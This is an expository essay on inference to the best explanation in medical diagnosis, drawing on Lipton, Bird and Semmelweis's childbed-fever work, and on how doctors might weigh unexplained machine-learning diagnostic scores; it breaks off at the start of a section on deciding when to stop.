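# Inference to the best explanation in medical diagnosis, and whether doctors can accept explanations from machine-learning systems

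## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose a man of sixty comes to a hospital with a fever and a cough, and his chest X-ray shows a shadow. The doctor provisionally diagnoses bacterial pneumonia, which would explain all three findings. The hospital also runs the X-ray through a machine-learning model, a program trained on the X-rays of thousands of earlier patients. The model returns a high score for tuberculosis, but no reason for the score. The doctor has to decide how much the score should count in choosing whether to treat the man for pneumonia or to isolate him and test his sputum for tuberculosis.

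Philosophers of science call the doctor's own reasoning here inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence well enough and better than the available rivals. The score comes from a different process, and it is far from obvious how someone who reasons from explanations should use it. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, list as one of the ethical problems with such systems that clinicians who cannot understand how a system reached its output cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) is devoted to disagreements of this kind. Other writers think that a good enough record of accuracy entitles a doctor to act on a score that nobody can explain.

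### Diagnosis and differential diagnosis

"Diagnosis" can mean either a process or its result. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes the process as a cycle. Clinicians gather information by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. They combine this information to form a working diagnosis, and repeat the cycle if that diagnosis does not yet account for the patient's problem.

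Early in the cycle there is usually more than one candidate. A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that might account for a patient's findings. For the man with the shadow on his lung, the list might be pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung cancer. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Communication of the Diagnosis* describes it as a list in order of priority, from which clinicians sometimes pick the most likely entry as their working diagnosis. The National Academies' committee used "working diagnosis" more loosely, for a single disease or for the whole list. When only one or two candidates remain, the clinicians check whether the leading one explains the signs and symptoms and fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single disease is enough.

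The committee describes the diagnosis a patient is finally given as the explanation of the health problem that the clinicians have settled on. They need not be certain of it before they start treatment, and the results of treatment can provide further evidence. If the man's fever has not come down after several days of antibiotics, pneumonia seems a weaker explanation than before.

### Deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation

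In a deductive inference, the premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, all pneumonia is inflammation of the lung and this man has pneumonia, so his lung is inflamed. Nobody can consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion.

Induction and inference to the best explanation offer no such guarantee. According to Igor Douven's *Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, induction appeals only to observed frequencies or statistics. If nine in ten of the hospital's pneumonia patients have recovered within a month on antibiotics, the doctor may expect this man to recover too, without any view about why antibiotics work. Inference to the best explanation can use frequencies, but it also depends on what a hypothesis would explain. The doctor infers an infection deep in the lung from the fever, the cough and the shadow, because such an infection would produce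 all three, whereas a common cold would leave the X-ray clear. Douven reports the view that physicians diagnose mainly in this way.

The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose account of the inference is the most developed, called steps like the doctor's "vertical", meaning that they go from what someone has observed to an unobserved state of affairs behind it. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a short article with the same title as his book, contrasted them with extrapolation, whose principle he summed up as "More of the Same". A doctor can extrapolate from past recoveries to the next recovery, but can extrapolate from a cough to an infection only if somebody has already established which earlier patients with coughs were infected, a condition that matters a good deal when machine learning is used.

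A small piece of logic shows why the word "best" is there. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a medical theory with a single rule, Covid19 → Breathlessness. Deduction runs along the arrow, from the disease to the symptom. A doctor who observes breathlessness and proposes Covid-19 runs against it, and the proposal counts as an explanation because

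{Covid19} ∪ {Covid19 → Breathlessness} ⊨ Breathlessness,

where ⊨ means that what stands on the right follows logically from what stands on the left. But add rules for asthma and heart failure, and both diseases pass the same test. The test yields candidates, and something further has to rank them. Lipton's proposal was to rank them by how much understanding each would give if it were true, which he called loveliness, and to ask of each why it would produce this finding rather than that one.

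Since the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, more evidence can undo it. If the man now mentions that he has lost ten kilograms since the spring, pneumonia may no longer be the best explanation of all the findings, even though the earlier ones have not changed. New evidence can undo an inductive conclusion in the same way, but the conclusion of a valid deduction still follows whatever premises are added.

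### Peirce, Harman and Lipton

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "abduction" for what he described in *MS 475-476* (1903), the manuscript of one of his Lowell Lectures, as "framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts". In abduction, somebody observes a surprising fact that would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Suspecting a hypothesis is weaker than accepting it, and Peirce left the testing to deduction and induction.

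The pattern has a well-known flaw, which Douven recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second premise, so anyone who reasons by the pattern must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt considered reading abduction instead as a way of choosing which hypotheses are worth testing from those people have already thought of, but he rejected that reading too. Douven adds that Peirce never wrote of a *best* explanation.

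Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence best, which Peirce left out of the term. Writers on medicine often keep closer to Peirce. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* describes diagnosis as a round of three steps: the clinician generates plausible explanations (abduction), works out what else to expect if each were correct (deduction), and compares those expectations with new evidence (induction). For the man with the cough, abduction puts tuberculosis on the list, deduction predicts bacteria in his sputum, and induction uses the laboratory result as evidence for or against the diagnosis. The two usages are easy to confuse, and this could do harm in a clinic, because a disease may be worth testing for long before there is enough evidence to accept it as the diagnosis. It is safer to use "abduction" only for proposing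 hypotheses worth pursuing.

The name "inference to the best explanation" comes from a 1965 article by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. He thought it corresponded roughly to what others called abduction. In a passage reproduced in the Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he preferred his own term as less misleading. Harman held that, because several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, "one must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before the inference is warranted.

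That is a demand on good inferences, and people do not always meet it. Aizawa, in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, objects to philosophers who assume that scientists who infer an explanation must first have considered its rivals. We need evidence to know which rivals, if any, somebody considered. This applies to doctors too, since some may settle on pneumonia without considering anything else. The claim that doctors diagnose by inference to the best explanation is partly a description of what they do and partly a standard for doing it well.

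Lipton's book *Inference to the Best Explanation* appeared in 1991, with a much enlarged second edition in 2004. Harman had argued that every warranted extrapolation from past cases is an inference to the best explanation. Lipton made the weaker claim that it is one important kind of inference among others, as the review of the second edition in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes. He also wrote that one infers the best of the "available competing explanations" only "when the best one is sufficiently good", so a doctor should not yet infer a diagnosis if every candidate explains the findings badly.

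On Lipton's account, the doctor decides whether the man has pneumonia by asking how well it *would* explain his cough. This reverses the natural picture, in which the doctor first establishes that he has pneumonia and then uses that fact to explain the cough. On Lipton's account, the shadow on the X-ray supports the same hypothesis that explains it. Lipton granted that this is somewhat circular but thought it harmless. An astronomer likewise explains the reddening of a star's light by the star's motion away from the earth, and knows of the motion from the reddening.

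### How a model arrives at its output

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. The most common method is supervised learning, in which every example carries the right answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, write the model as

ŷ = f_θ(x).

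Here x stands for a patient's features, θ for the parameters, and ŷ for the output. The features might be age and existing illnesses, or the brightness of each point in an X-ray. The developers collect past cases, each pairing a patient's features x with a label y, say 1 if the patient had tuberculosis and 0 if not.

If the untrained model gives 0.2 for a patient whose label is 1, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the cases. The developers then measure the model's performance on examples that were not used in training, which *Applications of machine learning and deep learning in musculoskeletal medicine* describes as the test of whether the model generalises.

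No one has to tell the computer what tuberculosis is or how it damages a lung. A pattern that goes along with the label reduces the error, whether the disease caused the pattern or the two just occurred together in the hospitals that supplied the data. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) describes training as induction, which yields a label, and contrasts it with inference to the best explanation, which yields an underlying reason. In Lipton's terms, the model extrapolates from an X-ray to a disease, which it can do because people have already worked out which of the earlier patients had the disease. If they made mistakes, the model reproduces their mistakes, a danger that *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* examines in models that predict depression.

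A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output in terms they understand. Secrecy can make a model opaque, but many models would stay opaque even if their developers published every parameter. Hatherley and colleagues, following Anders Søgaard, distinguish two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters, partly because these can depend on tiny details of the data, even the order of the cases. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the trained model gives a particular output for a particular input. Diagnostic models often contain millions of parameters, far more than anyone can hold in mind, so a doctor who inspected them would learn nothing about the man's X-ray.

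MYCIN, an early program for identifying the bacteria behind severe infections and recommending antibiotics, used rules that people could read. According to *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, such programs could provide a trace of their inference steps, though MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

### Clinical explanations and model explanations

Someone who asks for an explanation of the tuberculosis score may want to know why the man has a fever, a cough and a shadow on his lung, or why the model gave this score for this X-ray. An answer to the first question is a clinical explanation, which is about the patient. An answer to the second is a model explanation, which is about the software. Ethicists who call for "explainability" usually want a model explanation. *“Just” accuracy?*, for example, defines explainability as the possibility of knowing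 how and why an algorithm produced a particular output.

A doctor can have a model explanation without a clinical one, or a clinical explanation without a model one. The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* describes a tuberculosis model that used the type of X-ray machine as well as the images of patients' lungs. Suppose the hospital's model does the same and its engineers discover this. The model gave the man a higher score because his X-ray came from a type of machine whose patients in the training data had an unusually high rate of tuberculosis. The doctor now has a correct model explanation but is no nearer to a clinical one, because the type of machine could not have caused the man's fever.

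Suppose instead that the engineers find nothing, but the laboratory grows the tuberculosis bacterium from the man's sputum. The doctor can now explain the fever, the cough and the shadow, and start the right drugs. But no one knows why the model gave a high score. It may have responded to the shape of the shadow, or it may have responded to the scanner and been right by luck.

A model explanation is easy to mistake for a clinical explanation when it mentions something medical. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the same high reading is more unusual at thirty than at seventy, and a well-fitted model will use age to correct for this. An accurate explanation of the model would therefore have to mention age. A doctor who took it for a clinical explanation would wrongly conclude that being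 young makes the disease more likely.

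## How Lipton ranks explanations

Pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung cancer would each explain a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray. A doctor who wants to accept the best explanation needs some idea of what makes one explanation better than another. Harman mentioned only simplicity and a few other considerations, and Lipton tried to go further.

Lipton called an explanation self-evidencing when the facts it explains are also evidence for it. Pneumonia, for example, explains a shadow on a chest X-ray, and the shadow is evidence of pneumonia. According to an older account of evidence, the hypothetico-deductive model, a hypothesis gains support whenever something that follows from it turns out to be true. Lipton pointed out that this would let almost any fact count as evidence. To adapt his example, it follows from "this man has gout" that either he has gout or the sun will rise tomorrow.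 When the sun rises, the either-or statement is true, so the sunrise counts as evidence of gout. Lipton avoids this result by requiring a hypothesis to explain the evidence for it, and gout would not explain the sunrise.

### Two filters and a minimum standard

Lipton thought that people reach the best explanation through two filters, which Bird's *Eliminative Abduction* describes as two stages. First they think of a few plausible candidates and consider no others. Then they investigate those candidates and rank them by how good an explanation each would be. Walker's *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science* (2008), which defends Lipton, stresses that background beliefs matter at both stages. For example, a doctor in Oslo may not think of malaria until a feverish patient mentions a trip to Ghana, which also makes malaria a better explanation of the fever. If the true disease never gets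 through the first filter, ranking cannot find it, a difficulty known as the problem of the bad lot.

Taken literally, the phrase "inference to the best explanation" implies that people infer exactly one explanation for any set of facts. In practice they sometimes infer none, and sometimes accept two that do not compete. A doctor can accept, for example, that a man is breathless because of both asthma and heart failure. Lipton therefore limited the inference to competing explanations and required the best one to be good enough, though he gave no measure of how good that is. Bird draws a further condition from Lipton's account, that the best explanation should be much better than the second best. A doctor who finds that tuberculosis explains a patient's symptoms only slightly better than pneumonia does has little reason to be confident that the patient has tuberculosis.

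### Loveliness and likeliness

Lipton took the best explanation to be the "loveliest" one, which would give the most understanding if it were true. He thought that defining it as the most probable explanation was close to trivial, like saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. Scientists do infer the hypothesis they judge likeliest, but an account of inference should explain how they reach that judgement.

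An explanation can be likely without being lovely. Lipton's example is the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". The claim is almost certainly true, since a dormative power is just a power to put people to sleep, but it doesn't help anyone understand opium. Similarly, a patient who asks why her skin itches and is told that she has pruritus learns only the medical word for itching. An explanation can also be lovely but unlikely, as when one extremely rare disease would account for all of an old man's complaints.

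Lipton's central claim is that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, judging an explanation probable because it would give them so much understanding if true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power is very probable but not at all lovely. It is not a counterexample to Lipton's claim, because it does not compete with a deeper explanation in terms of opium's molecules and the nervous system, and a scientist can accept both. Similarly, a doctor can accept that a patient has pruritus (itching) and still ask whether liver disease or an allergy causes it. The doctor ranks only liver disease and the allergy, because only those two explanations compete.

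### Why this rather than that

How good an explanation is also depends on the exact question. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" are contrastive, and Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. Under his Difference Condition, to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event" in the case of not-Q (quoted in Lyons 2006, a review of the second edition of Lipton's book).

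Suppose Smith has paresis, a partial paralysis that syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. The fact P is that Smith has paresis, and the foil Q is that Jones has it. Smith's untreated syphilis is a cause of P. If Jones never had syphilis, the corresponding event, untreated syphilis in Jones, is absent, so Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis.

Doe, like Smith, had untreated syphilis, but he does not have paresis. The corresponding event is present in Doe's history, so Smith's syphilis cannot explain why he rather than Doe has paresis, although it is still a cause of his paresis. To explain the contrast, a doctor would have to find another difference between the two men.

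The obituary *In Memoriam Peter Lipton* gives another example. Lack of rain might explain why a famine occurred in Africa rather than in Europe, but not why it occurred in Africa rather than in India. Lipton did not think that every request for an explanation is contrastive, but he resisted the idea that "Why P rather than Q?" is just "Why P?" and "Why not Q?" put together. The case of Smith and Doe suggests why, since someone could give full histories of Smith's illness and Doe's health without picking out what made the difference between them.

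### Three challenges

Lipton accepted that a defender of his account must identify the features that make an explanation lovely, show that the explanations people judge likely tend to have those features, and show that people judge those explanations likely because they are lovely.

Lipton ranks explanations by their explanatory virtues. His candidates for these were scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity, and in a later book he added fruitfulness and fit with background beliefs. Some are easy to apply to a man who has a cough and has lost ten kilograms. Tuberculosis has greater scope than pneumonia because it explains the weight loss as well as the cough. It is also simpler than pneumonia plus a separate cause of weight loss.

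Lipton admitted that nobody has an uncontroversial analysis of other virtues, such as simplicity and unification, and that the same explanation may count as simple in one formulation and complex in another. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, adds that scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, as Lipton described them, belong to general hypotheses that explain many phenomena. Aizawa is concerned with explanations of single events, such as one electric current in one nerve fibre, and these virtues don't apply there. A diagnosis seems to fall between the two. It explains a single illness, but the illness usually has several findings, so a doctor can still ask how many of them the diagnosis covers.

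Lipton was optimistic that the loveliness of explanations would match judgements of their likeliness. Hypotheses that explain many observations accurately, or that specify a mechanism, tend to be better supported than those that do not. Contrastive questions also fit the evidence, because asking why one group of patients fell ill and another did not involves comparing cases much as a controlled experiment does.

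It is harder to show that loveliness guides the judgement. A critic can grant that likely explanations tend to be lovely and still hold that people judge them likely on other grounds. For example, a precise prediction is less probable beforehand than a vague one, so the probability calculus already implies that its success gives more support, without reference to understanding. Lipton saw that the closer the match he established between loveliness and likeliness, the easier it would be to credit the inference to something other than loveliness. He replied that his account describes more of our actual inferences than any rival does, and that the match itself needs explaining. If people select hypotheses for their loveliness, we should expect the ones they judge likeliest to be lovely, just as natural selection leads us to expect organisms to suit their environments.

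Barnes (1995), in *Inference to the loveliest explanation*, criticized Lipton's view with an example from seventeenth-century medicine, which Walker recounts. Some people treated sword wounds by rubbing a "sympathetic powder" on the sword. Soldiers treated this way tended to recover faster than those given established treatments, probably because the established treatments did harm and the powder left the wound alone. On Lipton's view, we reject the idea that the powder healed them because it is unlovely, since it replaces one mystery with another. Barnes argued that we reject it because we have extensive evidence that causes do not act on wounds at a distance.

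Walker answers that the powder is an unlovely explanation because of our background beliefs, which include this evidence. Loveliness can then still serve as a guide, but the more evidence we count as part of it, the closer it comes to likeliness, and the closer Lipton's claim comes to the remark about chefs. The blog post *Lipton on Inference to the Best Explanation* (2010), by a philosopher whose PhD rewrite Lipton supervised, describes a similar tension. Loveliness must differ from likeliness for Lipton's account to be informative, but the two must be connected for it to be credible.

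### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Lipton's main example comes from medicine. In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity wards. Medical students examined the women in Division I, and midwives attended those in Division II. Childbed fever, which was almost always fatal, was much more common in Division I. Bird gives death rates for 1841 to 1846 of 9.92% in Division I and 3.88% in Division II. Ignaz Semmelweis, who became an assistant in Division I in 1846, wanted to know why.

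Semmelweis could have been asking why women get childbed fever at all, or why more of them got it in Division I than in Division II. Most of his evidence concerns the contrast between the two divisions, and he used that contrast to test one candidate explanation after another.

Doctors of the time commonly blamed the fever on overcrowding in hospitals. But women tried to avoid Division I, which made Division II the more crowded ward.

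*Epidemic influences.* The miasma theory held that bad air from the local climate and rotting matter caused many diseases, including childbed fever. Divisions I and II shared the same climate and epidemics, so the air should have had the same effect in both wards. This explanation therefore fails the Difference Condition, because the corresponding event was also present in the foil, Division II.

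The students may have examined women more roughly than the midwives did, but Semmelweis thought the difference negligible compared with the trauma of birth. He reduced it anyway by excluding foreign students, whom he expected to be the least gentle, and the infection rate did not change.

A priest passed through Division I on his way to give dying women the last rites, and the sight of him might have frightened the other women into illness. He agreed to take a different route, but just as many women died.

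Women in Division I gave birth on their backs. Semmelweis had them deliver on their sides, but deaths again did not fall.

Early in 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died of a wound received during a post-mortem examination, with the same symptoms and lesions as the women. His death led Semmelweis to notice that the students, unlike the midwives, came to the ward from dissecting corpses. He concluded that the students were infecting the women with "cadaveric matter" carried on their hands. According to the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, he ordered washing with chlorinated lime in May 1847, and by 1848 the death rate was 1.2% in Division I and 1.3% in Division II. Bird's figures for 1847 to 1858 are 3.57% and 3.05%. The gap between the wards had shrunk from about six percentage points to about half a point, even though this period includes the months before the washing began.

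For Lipton, the infection hypothesis succeeds because it explains two contrasts: why women fell ill in Division I rather than Division II, and why women in Division I fell ill before the washing rather than after it.

Semmelweis concluded more than this. He held that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever, including the cases in Division II, where he supposed that the women had infected themselves. As Bird points out, that left him unable to explain why only about 0.5% of women died after giving birth at home. The evidence did establish that something on the students' hands, which washing removed, caused the difference between the wards. His claim that it was matter from corpses was plausible but, strictly speaking, false. An explanation of why more people fall ill in one place than another need not fully explain the disease.

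### Whether Semmelweis ranked his hypotheses

Bird noticed something odd in Lipton's treatment of this case. Lipton used it as his most detailed example of inferring the loveliest explanation, yet he never said what made infection lovelier than the priest. Bird thinks this is because Semmelweis had no need to rank his hypotheses. He had shown that the rivals were false. Bird calls such reasoning Holmesian inference, after Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you eliminate the impossible, whatever remains must be true. It has the following form:

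1. The fact has an explanation.
2. Only the hypotheses h₁, …, hₙ could explain it.
3. The evidence has falsified all of these except hₙ.
4. Therefore, hₙ explains the fact.

This is a deduction, so anyone who knows the premises can know the conclusion, however unlovely hₙ may be. The hard part is knowing that nothing outside the list could explain the fact. Bird concedes that Semmelweis did not know this when he had ruled out only his first five hypotheses. Ruling them out made infection likely, and Semmelweis then tested it directly with hand-washing, which removed one difference between the wards.

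Bird finds the same pattern in the search for the cause of AIDS. Researchers at first suspected recreational drugs, or repeated sexually transmitted infections that overloaded the immune system. In 1982 doctors found the syndrome in haemophiliacs and in recipients of blood transfusions, including a twenty-month-old baby, which ruled out both explanations. Manufacturers filtered the clotting agent that haemophiliacs used, which removed bacteria, so the cause was very likely a virus. This was not quite proof, because some other agent might have been small enough to pass through the filter. In 1983 Luc Montagnier isolated a particular virus, which confirmed that a virus was the cause.

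Bird reports a reply from Alex Broadbent, who denies that Semmelweis refuted the priest hypothesis. The priest's effect on the women may have been delayed, or his sudden absence may have alarmed them as much as his presence had. These explanations are consistent with the evidence but, in Broadbent's words, "incredibly unlovely". If he is right, people who claim to have eliminated a hypothesis have often judged it too poor an explanation to take seriously, so they have still relied on loveliness. Bird can answer that we can know something without ruling out such remote possibilities.

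Much of Lipton's account survives Bird's objection. Bird himself regards it as the best account we have of how people spread their confidence over hypotheses when more than one remains possible, adding only that in such cases we do not know that the loveliest is true. Doctors are usually in this position, since they can seldom experiment on one patient's illness as Semmelweis did on a whole ward. When two or three diseases remain possible, doctors have to rank them, and should be less confident in the top-ranked one than Semmelweis could be in blaming the students' hands. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, also contrasts inference to the best explanation with inference to the only explanation, and argues that finding explanations is a goal of its own, which the search for simple or unifying hypotheses cannot replace.

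Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, is more critical than Bird, and thinks that explanation played little if any part in Semmelweis's reasoning. He reads Semmelweis as using John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if a phenomenon occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause. Semmelweis stressed that "not even the smallest additional changes" in the ward's procedures accompanied the hand-washing. According to Lyons, Lipton answered this kind of criticism by saying that Mill's method gives no way to choose among causes nobody has observed. Norton's reading fits the hand-washing very well. It fits less well the earlier step from Kolletschka's death to invisible matter on the students' hands, because Semmelweis had to suspect that matter was there before he could try to remove it.

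Norton's wider complaint is that Lipton never defined his terms. We need the virtues to say what makes an explanation lovely, and each virtue needs its own definition. Lipton had already answered a similar charge from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. According to Cabrera's *Inference to the Best Explanation – An Overview*, Lipton compared explanation to grammar, which people use to understand their language although they cannot state its rules. Cabrera is not fully satisfied, because different theories of explanation allow different inferences. For instance, if every explanation had to cite a law of nature, Semmelweis's conclusion would not count as an explanation.

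Norton would rank hypotheses without appealing to explanatory virtues. In his view, we prefer one hypothesis to a rival because the evidence contradicts the rival, or because the rival needs extra assumptions that we have no evidence for. He calls this need an evidential debt. A doctor who sticks to pneumonia after hearing about the lost ten kilograms takes on such a debt, because the doctor must assume that something else caused the weight loss. Lipton would say that tuberculosis is the simpler explanation and has greater scope. Both would rank tuberculosis above pneumonia, but they would disagree about whether understanding has anything to do with the ranking.

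Aizawa objects to the contrastive questions. We can ask why the death rate was high in Division I and not in Division II without specifying that the rate in Division II was low. Semmelweis believed it was lower, so he designed his test to keep the priest out of Division I. If he had thought Division II was deadlier, he would more likely have sent the priest through both. It seems better wording could fix this, and Aizawa allows that philosophers might broaden the notion of a contrastive question to cover such cases.

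Aizawa (2026), in *A Material Theory of Abduction*, largely accepts Norton's criticisms but keeps the idea that explaining a fact gives a hypothesis some support. By "abduction" he means inferring a hypothesis because it explains something, without claiming that it is the best explanation or relying on a list of virtues. Aizawa and Headley (2022), in *Abduction and Composition*, had argued that scientists reason this way when they can intervene on a cell but cannot detect what happens inside it. The proposal avoids the multiplying definitions that Norton criticizes, but it is of limited use to a doctor choosing from a list of diseases. Pneumonia and tuberculosis can both explain a cough, and Aizawa offers no theory of how to choose between them.

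### Whether lovely explanations are likely to be true

Even if doctors do let loveliness guide them, it is a further question whether they should. Lipton named two objections after writers. Hungerford's objection is that loveliness is too subjective to guide inference. It is named after the novelist Margaret Hungerford, who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. Voltaire's objection recalls his mockery of the idea that ours is the best of all possible worlds. Lipton asked, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?"

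Lipton answered Hungerford's objection by saying that good inference does vary from person to person, because people have different evidence and background beliefs. Two doctors may ask different contrastive questions about the same patient and cite different causes, but they can both be right if the causes are compatible. Walker finds this reply incomplete because it may describe how we reason but gives us no reason to think that we reason well.

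Walker's own answer draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Scientists learn what a good explanation looks like from exemplars, model solutions that their whole community accepts, so they share a standard of loveliness. Because communities adopt exemplars that have solved problems where others failed, explanations that resemble them have a better-than-random chance of being true. In medicine, well-understood textbook cases might serve as exemplars.

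A community can share a bad exemplar. Supporters of the miasma theory could say that it explained why malaria was common in marshy areas, why crowded and dirty cities had more cholera, and why childbed fever came in waves and was worse in winter. The theory was false, but its scope and its fit with the beliefs of the time made it a lovely explanation of childbed fever. Lipton could reply that it did not explain the contrast between the wards, and that the infection hypothesis was a much lovelier explanation of that contrast. That seems right, but it suggests that a well-chosen contrast is a safer guide than scope.

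Lipton answered Voltaire's objection by saying that every method of inference beyond the observed facts has the same problem, so inference to the best explanation is no worse off than the rest. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can show such methods to be reliable without assuming that they are. According to Lyons, Lipton also argued that explanatory reasoning mostly agrees with Mill's methods and with probability theory, and so shares whatever strength they have. Walker thinks more needs to be said. Most people can see why past cases might be a guide to future ones, but it is much less obvious why an explanation should be true because it would help us understand something.

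Bas van Fraassen, a prominent critic of inference to the best explanation, denies that a theory's simplicity, scope and unification are reasons to believe it. As Cabrera recounts, he holds that these virtues are reasons to use a theory, whether or not we think it true. The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies that we don't need to prove in advance that the virtues lead to truth, so long as relying on them has led people to more truths than falsehoods. This is easier to check in medicine than in most subjects, because a culture, a biopsy or a post-mortem often reveals later what a patient had. Researchers could count how often the diagnosis that best explained the findings was the right one.

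## Drawing up the list of possible diagnoses

Before ranking the possible diagnoses, a doctor has to decide which of the patient's findings need explaining and think of diseases that might explain them. Neither task has a set procedure. Any patient presents more facts than a diagnosis could account for, such as an old scar, a recent divorce or a slightly fast pulse, and the doctor treats some as clues and ignores the rest. *The logic of medical reasoning* (Pietarinen and Stanley, 2025) describes this choice as a balance between settling on a diagnosis too early and gathering too much data.

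Doctors rely mostly on memory to think of possible diagnoses. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017) points out that they rarely come up with a completely new hypothesis. They usually recall a known disease and realise that it could explain their findings. They can't recall every disease, and they shouldn't try to, because nobody can keep dozens of hypotheses in mind at once, and testing for all of them would take too long and might harm the patient.

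### The bad lot

Suppose the doctor considers pneumonia, bronchitis and lung cancer for the man with the cough, and he actually has tuberculosis. However carefully the doctor ranks the three, the top-ranked diagnosis will be wrong. Bas van Fraassen raised this problem in 1989 against inference to the best explanation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest version of the rule he was attacking:

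Given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁, …, Hₙ of E, infer the truth of the Hᵢ that best explains E.

The premise is that one hypothesis is the best on the list, but the conclusion is that this hypothesis is true. The rule is reliable only if the best explanation on the list is usually better than every explanation that nobody has thought of. Otherwise we may believe "the best of a bad lot". Van Fraassen saw no reason to think that people are that good at coming up with the best explanation.

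One reply, which Lipton proposed in 1993, is to add the hypothesis that none of the others is true:

Hₙ₊₁ = ¬H₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Hₙ,

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Something on the extended list must now be true. But the new hypothesis predicts very little. "Some other disease" does not imply that bacteria will grow from the man's sputum, or that they won't, so the doctor cannot judge how well it explains the findings. It is still a useful reminder not to divide all one's confidence among the diseases on the list.

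Lipton requires that the best explanation also be good enough, and some experimental evidence suggests that people roughly follow this rule. A doctor who follows it would reject all the listed diseases if they fit badly, but could still accept a wrong diagnosis that fits well, as pneumonia does until the man mentions his weight loss.

The philosopher Theo Kuipers instead weakened the conclusion, so that we may infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. This removes the mismatch between premise and conclusion, but a doctor choosing a drug needs a stronger one. If the man has tuberculosis, pneumonia may well be closer to the truth than lung cancer, since pneumonia and tuberculosis are both infections, but the usual antibiotics for pneumonia will not cure him.

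Van Fraassen's argument seems less damaging in medicine than in theoretical physics. The true theory of a physical phenomenon may be one that nobody has thought of, whereas somebody has usually already described the patient's disease. The first AIDS patients were an exception. More often, the list is bad because the doctor didn't think of a disease they could have found in a textbook or learned about from a colleague. That is easier to correct, though it can take a long time. Pietarinen and Stanley cite average delays of 5 to 19 years between an adult's first symptoms of a rare disease and the correct diagnosis.

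### Stopping too early

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before verifying it, which ends the search for others. It can produce a bad lot, but a doctor can also close prematurely when the true disease is already on the list. Graber and colleagues analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine and found that cognitive factors, such as faulty knowledge or reasoning, contributed to about three quarters of them. According to *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, premature closure was the most common cognitive error.

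Analyses like Graber's begin with cases already known to have gone wrong, and hindsight makes it easy to see where the doctor should have kept looking. Experiments avoid this problem. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with a patient simulator, participants who started with a wrong diagnosis often finished with a wrong one. Participants who started with any diagnosis, right or wrong, asked fewer questions about the patient's history and rarely probed that diagnosis.

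Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to measure premature closure itself. They gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, some of which contained a conspicuous detail that suggested the wrong disease. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer with cirrhosis of the liver had had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, so a misled student might answer that the cancer had returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average accuracy was 0.27 without the misleading detail, 0.17 when it came at the end of the case and 0.11 when it came at the beginning.

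The students read slightly faster when the detail came first, taking 0.44 seconds per word rather than 0.49. We would expect them to read more slowly if the detail had left them weighing two diagnoses, so this suggests that they had made up their minds and were paying less attention to the rest. It is not conclusive, because they may have gone on reading only to confirm their first idea, which is a different mistake. The researchers had also told the students to work as quickly as possible and told them that first impressions are often correct, which may have exaggerated the effect.

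Al Essa and colleagues stress that a lack of knowledge makes people vulnerable to such details. In earlier studies, the details did not mislead physicians who knew which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. If so, teaching doctors what would be different if the patient had the other disease may do more good than telling them to keep an open mind.

### Deciding when to stop

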